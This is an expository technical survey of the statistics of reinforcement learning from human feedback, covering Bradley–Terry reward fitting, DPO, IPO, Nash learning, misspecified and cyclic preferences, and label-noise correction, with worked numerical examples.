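# Statistical challenges in reinforcement learning from human feedback: misspecified models, data needs and the generalisation of learned preferences

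## How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Raters pick the response they prefer from two responses to the same prompt. A reward model, fitted to many such choices, gives any response a numerical score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Developers use RLHF for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which nobody has managed to express as a formula but people can usually judge by comparing two responses.

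Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their three steps are still the template. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's responses to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the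 model to raise its reward on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

In mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, that check can now serve as the reward, but open-ended conversation still depends on preference data. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same small base model with each kind of reward. It reached a 61% win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 when trained with a preference-trained reward model and chat prompts, compared with at most 35% when trained with answer-checking alone. Its mathematics scores were much the same in both cases.

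*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this process in statistical terms. The prompt is a covariate, the response is a draw from a conditional distribution, and the rater's label is a noisy comparison of two hidden utilities. In this framing, RLHF is an estimation problem followed by a decision problem, and errors in the estimate carry into the decision.

### A comparison as a random outcome

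A language model can be treated as a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. Because the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, that probability is a product of token probabilities. It is easy to compute for any one response, but summing over all possible responses is infeasible.

In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of judgements from 1,500 people in 75 countries, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred that answer. The label is a single bit that records which answer the rater preferred, but not whether they cared about the fact, the caution or the length.

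To get from bits to scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a reward r(x, y) for every prompt and response, and sets the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into about 0.73, and a difference of 5 into about 0.99. The reward difference is therefore the log-odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing y₁ to the probability of choosing y₂.

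A toy case makes the rest concrete. There is one prompt and it has three possible responses, a1, a2 and a3, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model then prefer

- a2 to a1 with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73,
- a1 to a3 with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73,
- a2 to a3 with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

The last figure follows from the other two. Log-odds add along a chain, so comparisons of a2 with a1 and of a1 with a3 are enough to predict the outcome of a2 against a3, without any labels for that pair. This additivity is much of the reason the model needs fewer labels, but it is also a strong assumption about people, whose choices may not satisfy it.

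### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

The rewards are unknown, so RLHF estimates them by maximum likelihood: it looks for the reward function under which the observed choices would have been most probable. With n comparisons, and with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other one, the fit maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ)).

Suppose raters compare a2 with a1 a hundred times and choose a2 in 73 of them. The log-likelihood of a reward difference Δ is 73 log σ(Δ) + 27 log σ(−Δ). Its derivative, 73 − 100σ(Δ), is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.73, so the fitted model reproduces the observed win rate. The estimate is therefore Δ = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, compared with a true value of 1.

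Real datasets rarely repeat a pair, so the reward model has to share information across prompts and responses. Theorists most often study a linear reward, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the text, and η is a list of d weights to estimate. The difference of two rewards is then η·(φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)). Substituting this into the likelihood gives ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with differences of features as its predictors. The number of features is large, 4,096 for the language model LLaMA 7B. Practitioners usually train the whole network along with the final weights, so the linear theory simplifies what they do.

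Counting n takes some care because pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. Ouyang and colleagues asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together gave better results. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, add that splitting a ranking into pairs loses some information. The pairwise fit and a likelihood for the whole ranking both converge on the truth, but the whole-ranking estimate has less variance.

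### What comparisons can identify

Adding 100 to all three rewards in the example makes them 101, 102 and 100 but leaves the differences between them unchanged. The comparison probabilities therefore stay the same, and no amount of data could distinguish the two sets of rewards. The same is true if we replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt alone. Comparisons therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

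A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the model did better on the first. The average reward over many prompts is also arbitrary because, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, adding f(x) to the reward shifts that average by the average of f. They cancel the shift by measuring a policy's reward relative to that of a fixed policy. Ouyang and colleagues instead set the constant by convention, so that the contractors' own written answers scored zero on average.

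Comparisons can, however, determine the scale of the reward. Doubling the rewards to 2, 4 and 0 would raise the chance of a2 beating a1 from 0.73 to 0.88, and enough data would reveal the change. The fit estimates the size of a reward gap from how often raters choose the lower-reward option, which is possible only because the logistic curve matches each frequency to a gap. If raters chose a2 all hundred times, the likelihood would keep rising as Δ grew, so no finite Δ would maximise it. Theorists rule this out by capping the length of the weight vector.

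The comparisons also have to link the responses to one another. If no rater compared a3 with a1 or a2, and a3 shared no features with them, the likelihood would be the same whatever reward a3 was assigned.

### From the reward to a policy

With a reward in hand, the obvious step is to train the policy to make its expected reward as large as possible. RLHF normally maximises something more cautious, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage:

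J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is taken over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)); it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Some recent work omits the penalty; Yin and colleagues, for example, set β to 0 throughout.

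This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out the KL divergence and taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β] = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator in the last expression would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and define

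π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π⋆ leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β log Z.

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the optimal policy is π⋆. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. Adding a constant to all the rewards multiplies every term by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. The part of the reward that comparisons cannot identify therefore does not affect the optimal policy. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a finite neural network may not be able to represent every distribution.

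In the example, let the reference policy be uniform and set β = 1. The last column of the table anticipates the next step.

| Response | True reward r | π_ref | exp(r/β) | π⋆ | β log(π⋆/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| a2 | 2 | 0.33 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| a3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −1.31 |

Mean reward rises from 1.00 under the reference policy to 1.58 under π⋆. Always answering a2 would raise it to 2, but the KL divergence from the uniform policy would be log 3 ≈ 1.10. The full objective would then be only 0.90, compared with 1.00 for the untrained reference policy and 1.31 for π⋆. Lowering β weakens the KL penalty, so the optimal policy chooses a2 more often. Its probability of choosing a2 is 0.87 at β = 0.5 and approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

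Computing Z is infeasible for a real language model because it requires summing over every possible response. The two-stage method therefore needs a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO, which approaches π⋆ by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy to favour the better ones.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for π⋆ can be run backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

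r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Every reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy gives the reward back, up to the term β log Z(x). That term is the same for every response to a given prompt. It is exactly the kind of constant that comparisons cannot detect, so when the expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model, it cancels:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log(π⋆(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π⋆(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

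The sum that nobody could compute has gone, and so has the reward. What is left is a model of raters' choices whose only unknown is a policy. Replace π⋆ with the policy in training, π, fit it by maximum likelihood as before, and the result is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over the comparisons in the dataset:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

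Minimising this requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. The table's last column gives its values for the example as −0.31, 0.69 and −1.31, which are the true rewards 1, 2 and 0, each reduced by 1.31.

Each comparison contributes to the gradient of the loss by pushing the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other down. Its weight is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the opposite choice. At the start π equals π_ref, so all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has weight one half. At the optimum the contributions cancel. Of the comparisons between a2 and a1, the 73% that favour a2 have weight 0.27, and the 27% that favour a1 have weight 0.73.

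Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. As long as π_ref gives every response some probability, each set of rewards that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt matches exactly one implicit reward. With unlimited data and no limits on the reward model or the policy, two-stage RLHF and DPO therefore produce the same π⋆. With real networks the results can differ, because a limited policy may be unable to express the reward that fits best. DPO also uses π_ref while fitting the preference data, whereas the two-stage method uses it only after the reward has been fitted.

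### Three sources of error

Estimation error comes from having finitely many comparisons. With a hundred comparisons of a2 and a1, the standard error of the fitted reward difference is about 0.23, so a2 could easily win 68 times instead of the expected 73, which would put the fitted difference at 0.75. A policy optimised for that figure, with the other rewards correct, earns a mean true reward of 1.50, when 1.58 was possible. For the linear model, Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fitted weights is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Halving this error takes about four times as many comparisons.

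A model is misspecified when no member of the assumed family matches the process that produced the data. Suppose the only feature in the reward model is length, and a1 and a2 are equally long. The model must then give them the same reward, however often raters prefer a2. As the number of comparisons grows, spread evenly over the three pairs, the fitted reward for a1 and a2 converges to 1.42 above that of a3. The resulting policy gives a1 and a2 a probability of 0.45 each and has an expected true reward of 1.34. More data makes the estimates more precise but does not remove this error.

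Change of distribution arises when the reward model fits well on the responses that raters compared, but the policy then moves to others. Suppose raters compared only a1 with a2, and the reward model, extrapolating from some feature of the text, gives a3 a reward of 3. The optimised policy puts probability 0.67 on a3. Its mean reward is 2.58 according to the reward model, but its true mean reward is 0.58, lower than before training. As Liu and colleagues stress, accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guard against this error, because those comparisons also come from the old distribution. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that always takes the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every n above 1, even though the Bradley–Terry model and the linear reward are both correct. Comparisons that include the responses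 the new policy favours will reduce the error, but further comparisons of a1 with a2 will not.

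## What a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when preferences do not fit it

The length-only reward model failed because length alone could not represent the raters' preferences, even though their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score can still be misspecified if no set of scores reproduces the way people choose.

### What the model assumes about raters

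In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions about raters that yield the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume that every response has a fixed true utility, and that a randomly drawn rater perceives this utility plus a personal bias and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has the standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses.

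The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, so if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C. It also fixes the size of that last majority, because log-odds add along a chain. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. If raters chose A over C only 70% of the time, their preferences would still give a consistent ranking but would not fit the model.

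Bradley–Terry assumes that the noise in a judgement depends only on the reward gap. Raters might prefer an essay to a copy of it with one typo added 99% of the time, and to a quite different essay 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry then implies that the different essay beats the copy with the typo about 99% of the time. It would more plausibly win a little under half the time, since a typo hardly matters to someone choosing between two different essays.

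A third assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding an option does not change the ratio in which people choose the others. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle from 1960. Half of all travellers prefer a red bus to a blue one. Two companies run red buses, and travellers are evenly split between the two companies. The assumption implies that two thirds of travellers will choose a red bus when all three buses are on offer, although only half prefer red.

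Psychologists have long disagreed about how often individuals have cyclic preferences. But a population can have a cycle even if none of its members does, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

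### When a dataset fits the model

Most theory starts by supposing that rewards exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a comparison drawn from the dataset's source has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The conditional preference distribution is

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)),

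which is the share of the comparisons between y and y′ that y wins. It exists whether or not anything like a reward lies behind the choices.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent ω exactly when there is a positive function h such that, for every pair that raters compare,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then log h. If the condition holds, multiplying the odds of each response beating the next around a closed loop must give 1, because each h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. In a cycle of three responses where each beats the next 70% of the time, the product is (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, so the condition fails.

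The condition holds automatically if a developer draws winners from a distribution p₊ and, independently, losers from p₋. The ratio above then factorises with h = p₊/p₋, so the fitted reward is log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). This is the case for synthetic datasets that pair a strong model's output with a weak model's output. The reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a given response, and no one needs to have judged the responses.

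Independence between the winning and losing responses is sufficient for the data to fit a Bradley–Terry model, but not necessary. In ordinary RLHF, a rater chooses between two responses drawn from the same policy. This choice generally makes the winner and loser dependent, but the data still fit the model whenever the rater follows it. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning sign, as in a dataset whose good responses are edited versions of the bad ones.

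### What the fit converges to

When the condition fails, maximum likelihood still returns an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of

E[ KL( ω(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ) ],

where each KL divergence is between two yes-or-no outcomes with the stated probabilities. The expectation runs over prompts and pairs in proportion to how often raters compare them. The fit is therefore a projection: it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with closeness weighted by comparison frequency. If some Bradley–Terry model matches ω, the distance is zero and the fit recovers ω on every pair that raters compare. DPO performs a projection of a related kind, onto the preferences that its policies can express.

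Setting the derivative to zero gives a more concrete description. If every response has its own free score, then at the optimum

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ω(i ≻ j)] = 0 for every response i,

where wᵢⱼ is the frequency of comparisons between i and j. The model gets each response's overall number of wins right. It can be wrong about every single pair, provided that the errors cancel.

In this example, preferences form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The table shows how the limiting fit changes with the share of A–C comparisons, when the rest are split equally between A–B and B–C.

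| A–C comparisons, relative to each other pair | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: B beats C | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| One tenth as many | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Half as many | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Equally many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice as many | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| *True probability* | *0.70* | *0.70* | *0.30* |

The raters are the same in every row, and only the number of comparisons per pair changes. With equal counts, every response wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and don't reflect the raters' strong preferences. If raters almost never compare A with C, the model's prediction for that pair comes almost entirely from the other two pairs. It predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. If raters compare A with C twice as often as the other pairs, the ranking reverses to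 C, B, A.

The error carries over to the policy. In the first row, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.62, B with 0.27 and C with 0.11. Each response wins half the time against the uniform policy, counting ties as half, so the trained policy also wins only half the time, despite a KL divergence of 0.20 from the reference. A policy that always answered C would beat the trained policy 57% of the time.

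The fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the compared responses. Munos and colleagues conclude that a developer who collects new comparisons after a round of training may therefore get a different reward, even if the raters' preferences have not changed.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data with 16 items, each used as both a prompt and a response, and a known reward computed by a small neural network. They made a misspecified copy of the data by adding loops of three responses to the preferences, which changed neither the comparison frequencies nor the reward to which the fit should converge. They trained the same kind of network on each version.

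| Comparisons | Error in probabilities, well specified | Error in probabilities, misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases, with a final error of 0.098 for the well-specified data and 0.073 for the misspecified data. A thousandfold increase in data cut the error in the predicted probabilities by 60% for the well-specified data but by only 35% for the misspecified data. That second error was still falling slowly at the end, so its final value of 0.066 is not its lower limit. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but the size of the gap depends on how strongly the researchers perturbed the data, so it does not show how far real preference datasets depart from the model.

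### Correlated rewards

Bradley–Terry also omits correlations between a rater's preferences for different responses. Someone who liked one terse answer will probably like another, but a model with independent noise makes the same prediction about a new response regardless of the rater's earlier choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the correlated probit model, which allows for these correlations. Each rater's utilities for m responses are drawn from a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the rater picks the response with the highest utility.

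They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot identify this model. For any μ and Σ with three or more responses, infinitely many other choices of μ and Σ give the same probability for every pair. If all the means are zero, for example, each response in a pair is preferred half the time, whatever the correlations. The correlations still affect choices among three responses. If two are near-duplicates and the third is unrelated to them, people would pick the third about half the time, compared with one-third of the time if the utilities were independent and equally variable.

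Asking raters for the best of three responses solves the identification problem. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such data determine μ and Σ, up to a shift and a scale that cannot be identified from any choice data. They also give an algorithm for which the amount of data required grows roughly as m²/ε² for accuracy ε, which is close to the minimum possible. The guarantee is less useful than this rate suggests because it also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the least likely ordering of any three responses. Since γ is at most one sixth, this factor is at least 6²⁴.

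In the experiments, a model was given one person's ranking of four items and predicted that person's choice between two others. On synthetic data with zero means and strong correlations, training on three-way choices gave 79% accuracy, while training the same model on pairs gave 50%, no better than guessing. The benefit was much smaller on real data about films, jokes and sushi. On the sushi dataset in which every person ranked every item, accuracy was 68% with three-way training and 66% for the ordinary logistic model, and on most of the film datasets the two were equally accurate. Some items are more popular than others, and a single score captures that. Correlations mattered more for choosing a set. The best menu of two under the logistic model was two kinds of tuna, whereas the correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which appeals to different people. None of these datasets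 contains responses from language models.

### Modelling preferences without a reward

The most direct way to handle cyclic preferences is to stop giving each response its own score. A general preference model instead takes a prompt and two responses together, and outputs the probability p that a rater prefers the first. The only built-in constraint is that swapping the responses turns p into 1 − p. One such model passes a skew-symmetric score, s(y, y′) = −s(y′, y), through the logistic function σ. This can produce a cycle. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle and s is 0.98 times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second, each response beats the next with probability σ(0.85) ≈ 0.70.

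*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a model of this type on four datasets built around cycles, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. The model reached 100% accuracy on all four, while Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 50% and 63%. Their low scores were close to guaranteed, since a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in such a cycle right. The test shows that the new model can learn cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain many.

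The flexibility leaves more to estimate, since ten responses to a prompt have nine free reward differences but 45 free pairwise probabilities. Without additive log-odds, comparisons of A with B and of B with C no longer determine anything about A and C, so a prediction for that pair without direct comparisons depends on whatever structure the network imposes. The model also no longer gives each response a single reward to maximise, so the policy needs a new objective.

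Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose the win rate against a fixed policy μ, usually the one that wrote the compared responses. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises

E[p(y ≻ y′ | x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

The derivation from the previous section still applies when the win rate against μ replaces the reward, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, replacing p in the objective with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), recovers ordinary RLHF. In the log-odds version, a rise in win rate from 0.95 to 0.99 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.84.

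The main attraction of IPO is that win rates cannot exceed 1. If raters always prefer y to y′, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces y′, however large β is. Small samples create this situation even when people disagree: if the true preference is 80%, three comparisons will be unanimous for y about half the time. IPO avoids the problem by minimising a squared error,

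( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²,

averaged over the comparisons. With a uniform reference policy, two responses and β = 1, even unanimous labels raise the preferred response only to a probability of 0.62. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less than DPO from the infinite-reward problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

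IPO also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO gives every labelled pair the same target margin, which pushes too hard on pairs of nearly equal quality and too little on clear-cut ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so each probability can still drift away from the reference policy. IPO's result also depends on the opponent μ. In the cyclic example, if μ is uniform, all three responses have a win rate of 0.50 and IPO leaves a uniform reference policy unchanged. If μ produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the win rates are 0.64 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.36 for C, and IPO moves the policy towards A.

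Munos and colleagues remove the fixed opponent. Their Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

π⋆ = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

This is a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. The solution, π⋆, is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by switching policies, and no policy beats π⋆ more than half the time. For the cycle, π⋆ is the uniform mixture however often each pair is compared, as long as the preference model has learned all three probabilities.

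They argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better. In their example, three types of rater each hold one strict preference, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward picks one response every time, and a small shift in the population changes which one. That contrast depends on omitting the KL penalty from RLHF. The fitted rewards in the example are nearly equal, so a policy trained with a moderate β and a uniform reference would also be close to uniform and change smoothly as the population shifts.

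Finding the equilibrium takes more work than maximising a reward. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that, with a KL penalty of strength β in the game, the policy after T steps is within a KL divergence of 8/(β²(T + 1)) of the equilibrium. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes, it also treats the preference model as known, so it leaves out estimation error. Each training step also needs two responses and a judgement of the pair.

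On a summarisation task judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, the best Nash-MD variant beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but beat the RLHF baseline only 15% of the time, which is some evidence against training against a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully and say they meant to illustrate Nash learning, not to establish that it is better.

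### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds, arguing that a developer who uses the reward to pick the best of several responses needs only the order to be right. Any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same response. In the example of three ranked responses, where the higher-ranked one is preferred 70% of the time in every pair, Bradley–Terry fitted to equal numbers of comparisons per pair predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. All three probabilities are wrong, but the order is correct.

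If only the order of responses matters, methods other than Bradley–Terry can also be used. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from a single response, whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with gold reward models in place of human raters, and scored each reward model by the quality of the response it picked from 500. The classifiers generally did better, and Bradley–Terry beat them only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

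However, these runs provide little evidence about misspecification. The simulated raters chose the better response with probability σ(aΔ), where Δ is the gap in gold reward r and a sets their reliability. This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward a·r, so the model that performed worse on noisy labels was based on the correct assumption about raters. Its disadvantage must have come from finite data or from training.

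The argument from ranking also weakens when the reward is used to train a policy with a KL penalty, because π⋆ depends on the size of the reward gaps. In the earlier example, a1, a2 and a3 had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Fitted rewards of 1, 1.1 and 0 preserve this order, but at β = 1 the resulting policy chooses a2 with probability 0.45 instead of 0.67 and earns a mean true reward of 1.30 instead of 1.58. The argument fails entirely for cyclic preferences, because Sun and colleagues assume that a true utility exists, and every possible ranking of a cycle gets at least one pair wrong.

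## When raters disagree: noise, differing values and the choice of what to estimate

A pooled dataset records only which response won, so it mixes individual raters' inconsistency, differences in how reliable raters are, and real differences in what they want. A developer can treat inconsistency and unreliability as noise around a shared reward. When raters' values differ, each rater may still have a true utility for every response, but there is no shared reward, and the developer has to decide what the reward model should estimate.

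### Inconsistency, reliability and values

A common model, which Liu and colleagues review, keeps one reward r for everyone and gives each rater j a reliability κ_j:

P(rater j prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(κ_j (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

A rater with κ_j = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large κ_j almost always picks the response with the higher reward. If all raters have the same κ, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Inconsistency then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

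Differences in rater reliability distort the size of the fitted reward gaps. Suppose half the raters have κ = 2 and the other half pick at random. For a true gap of 1, the better response wins (0.88 + 0.50)/2 = 69% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.80. For a true gap of 2, it wins 74% of the time, and the fitted gap is only 1.05. The fitted gap can't exceed log 3 ≈ 1.10, however large the true gap, because the random raters pick the worse response in a quarter of all comparisons. The fitted rewards still rank the responses correctly if every pair gets the same mix of raters and the same number of comparisons.

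Estimating κ_j requires a record of who gave each label. Even then, the data determine only the ratios between raters' κ_j values, since doubling every reward and halving every κ_j leaves every probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues add that a single κ_j per rater may not be enough, because the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

Differences in values can reverse the order. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B by 2 units and 30% prefer B to A by 10, and each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1. The pooled chance of choosing A is

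0.7 σ(2) + 0.3 σ(−10) ≈ 0.62,

so the fitted reward favours A by 0.48. Average utility favours B, by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, training on the pooled reward raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowers average utility by 0.19.

The minority loses because the logistic function is nearly flat at large gaps. If the minority preferred B by 2 units instead of 10, the pooled chance of choosing A would rise only from 0.62 to 0.65, but average utility would then favour A by 0.8.

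Rates of agreement between raters do not show whether disagreement comes from noise or from differing values. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a separate group of contractors agreed about 77% of the time. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if each independently picked A with probability 0.84, but also if 84% of people always picked A and the rest always picked B. Asking the same person twice would distinguish the two populations, because people would agree with their own earlier answers 73% of the time in the first and always in the second.

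### Correcting for flipped labels

If the disagreement is noise, a developer can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped with the same probability ε, below one half. Random raters fit this assumption. In the example above, if half the raters pick at random, the effect is the same as flipping a quarter of the careful raters' labels.

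Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a label as observed, and L′ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. Robust DPO minimises

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. When the correct label appears with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, the loss for the correct label has expected weight [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1, and the loss for the wrong label has expected weight zero.

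If the true gap is 1 and the flip rate is 20%, the better response wins 64% of the observed comparisons instead of 73%. Ordinary DPO then converges to a gap of 0.57, while robust DPO converges to 1. A popular alternative, conservative DPO or label smoothing, minimises (1 − ε)L + εL′, which in effect flips the labels a second time and gives a gap of 0.34. It does not correct for the noise, though it can discourage overfitting in a small dataset.

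Chowdhury and colleagues also reject a loss that builds the flips into the likelihood, −log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)], where h is the difference in implicit reward, because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the loss also recovers the true gap with unlimited data if ε is correct.

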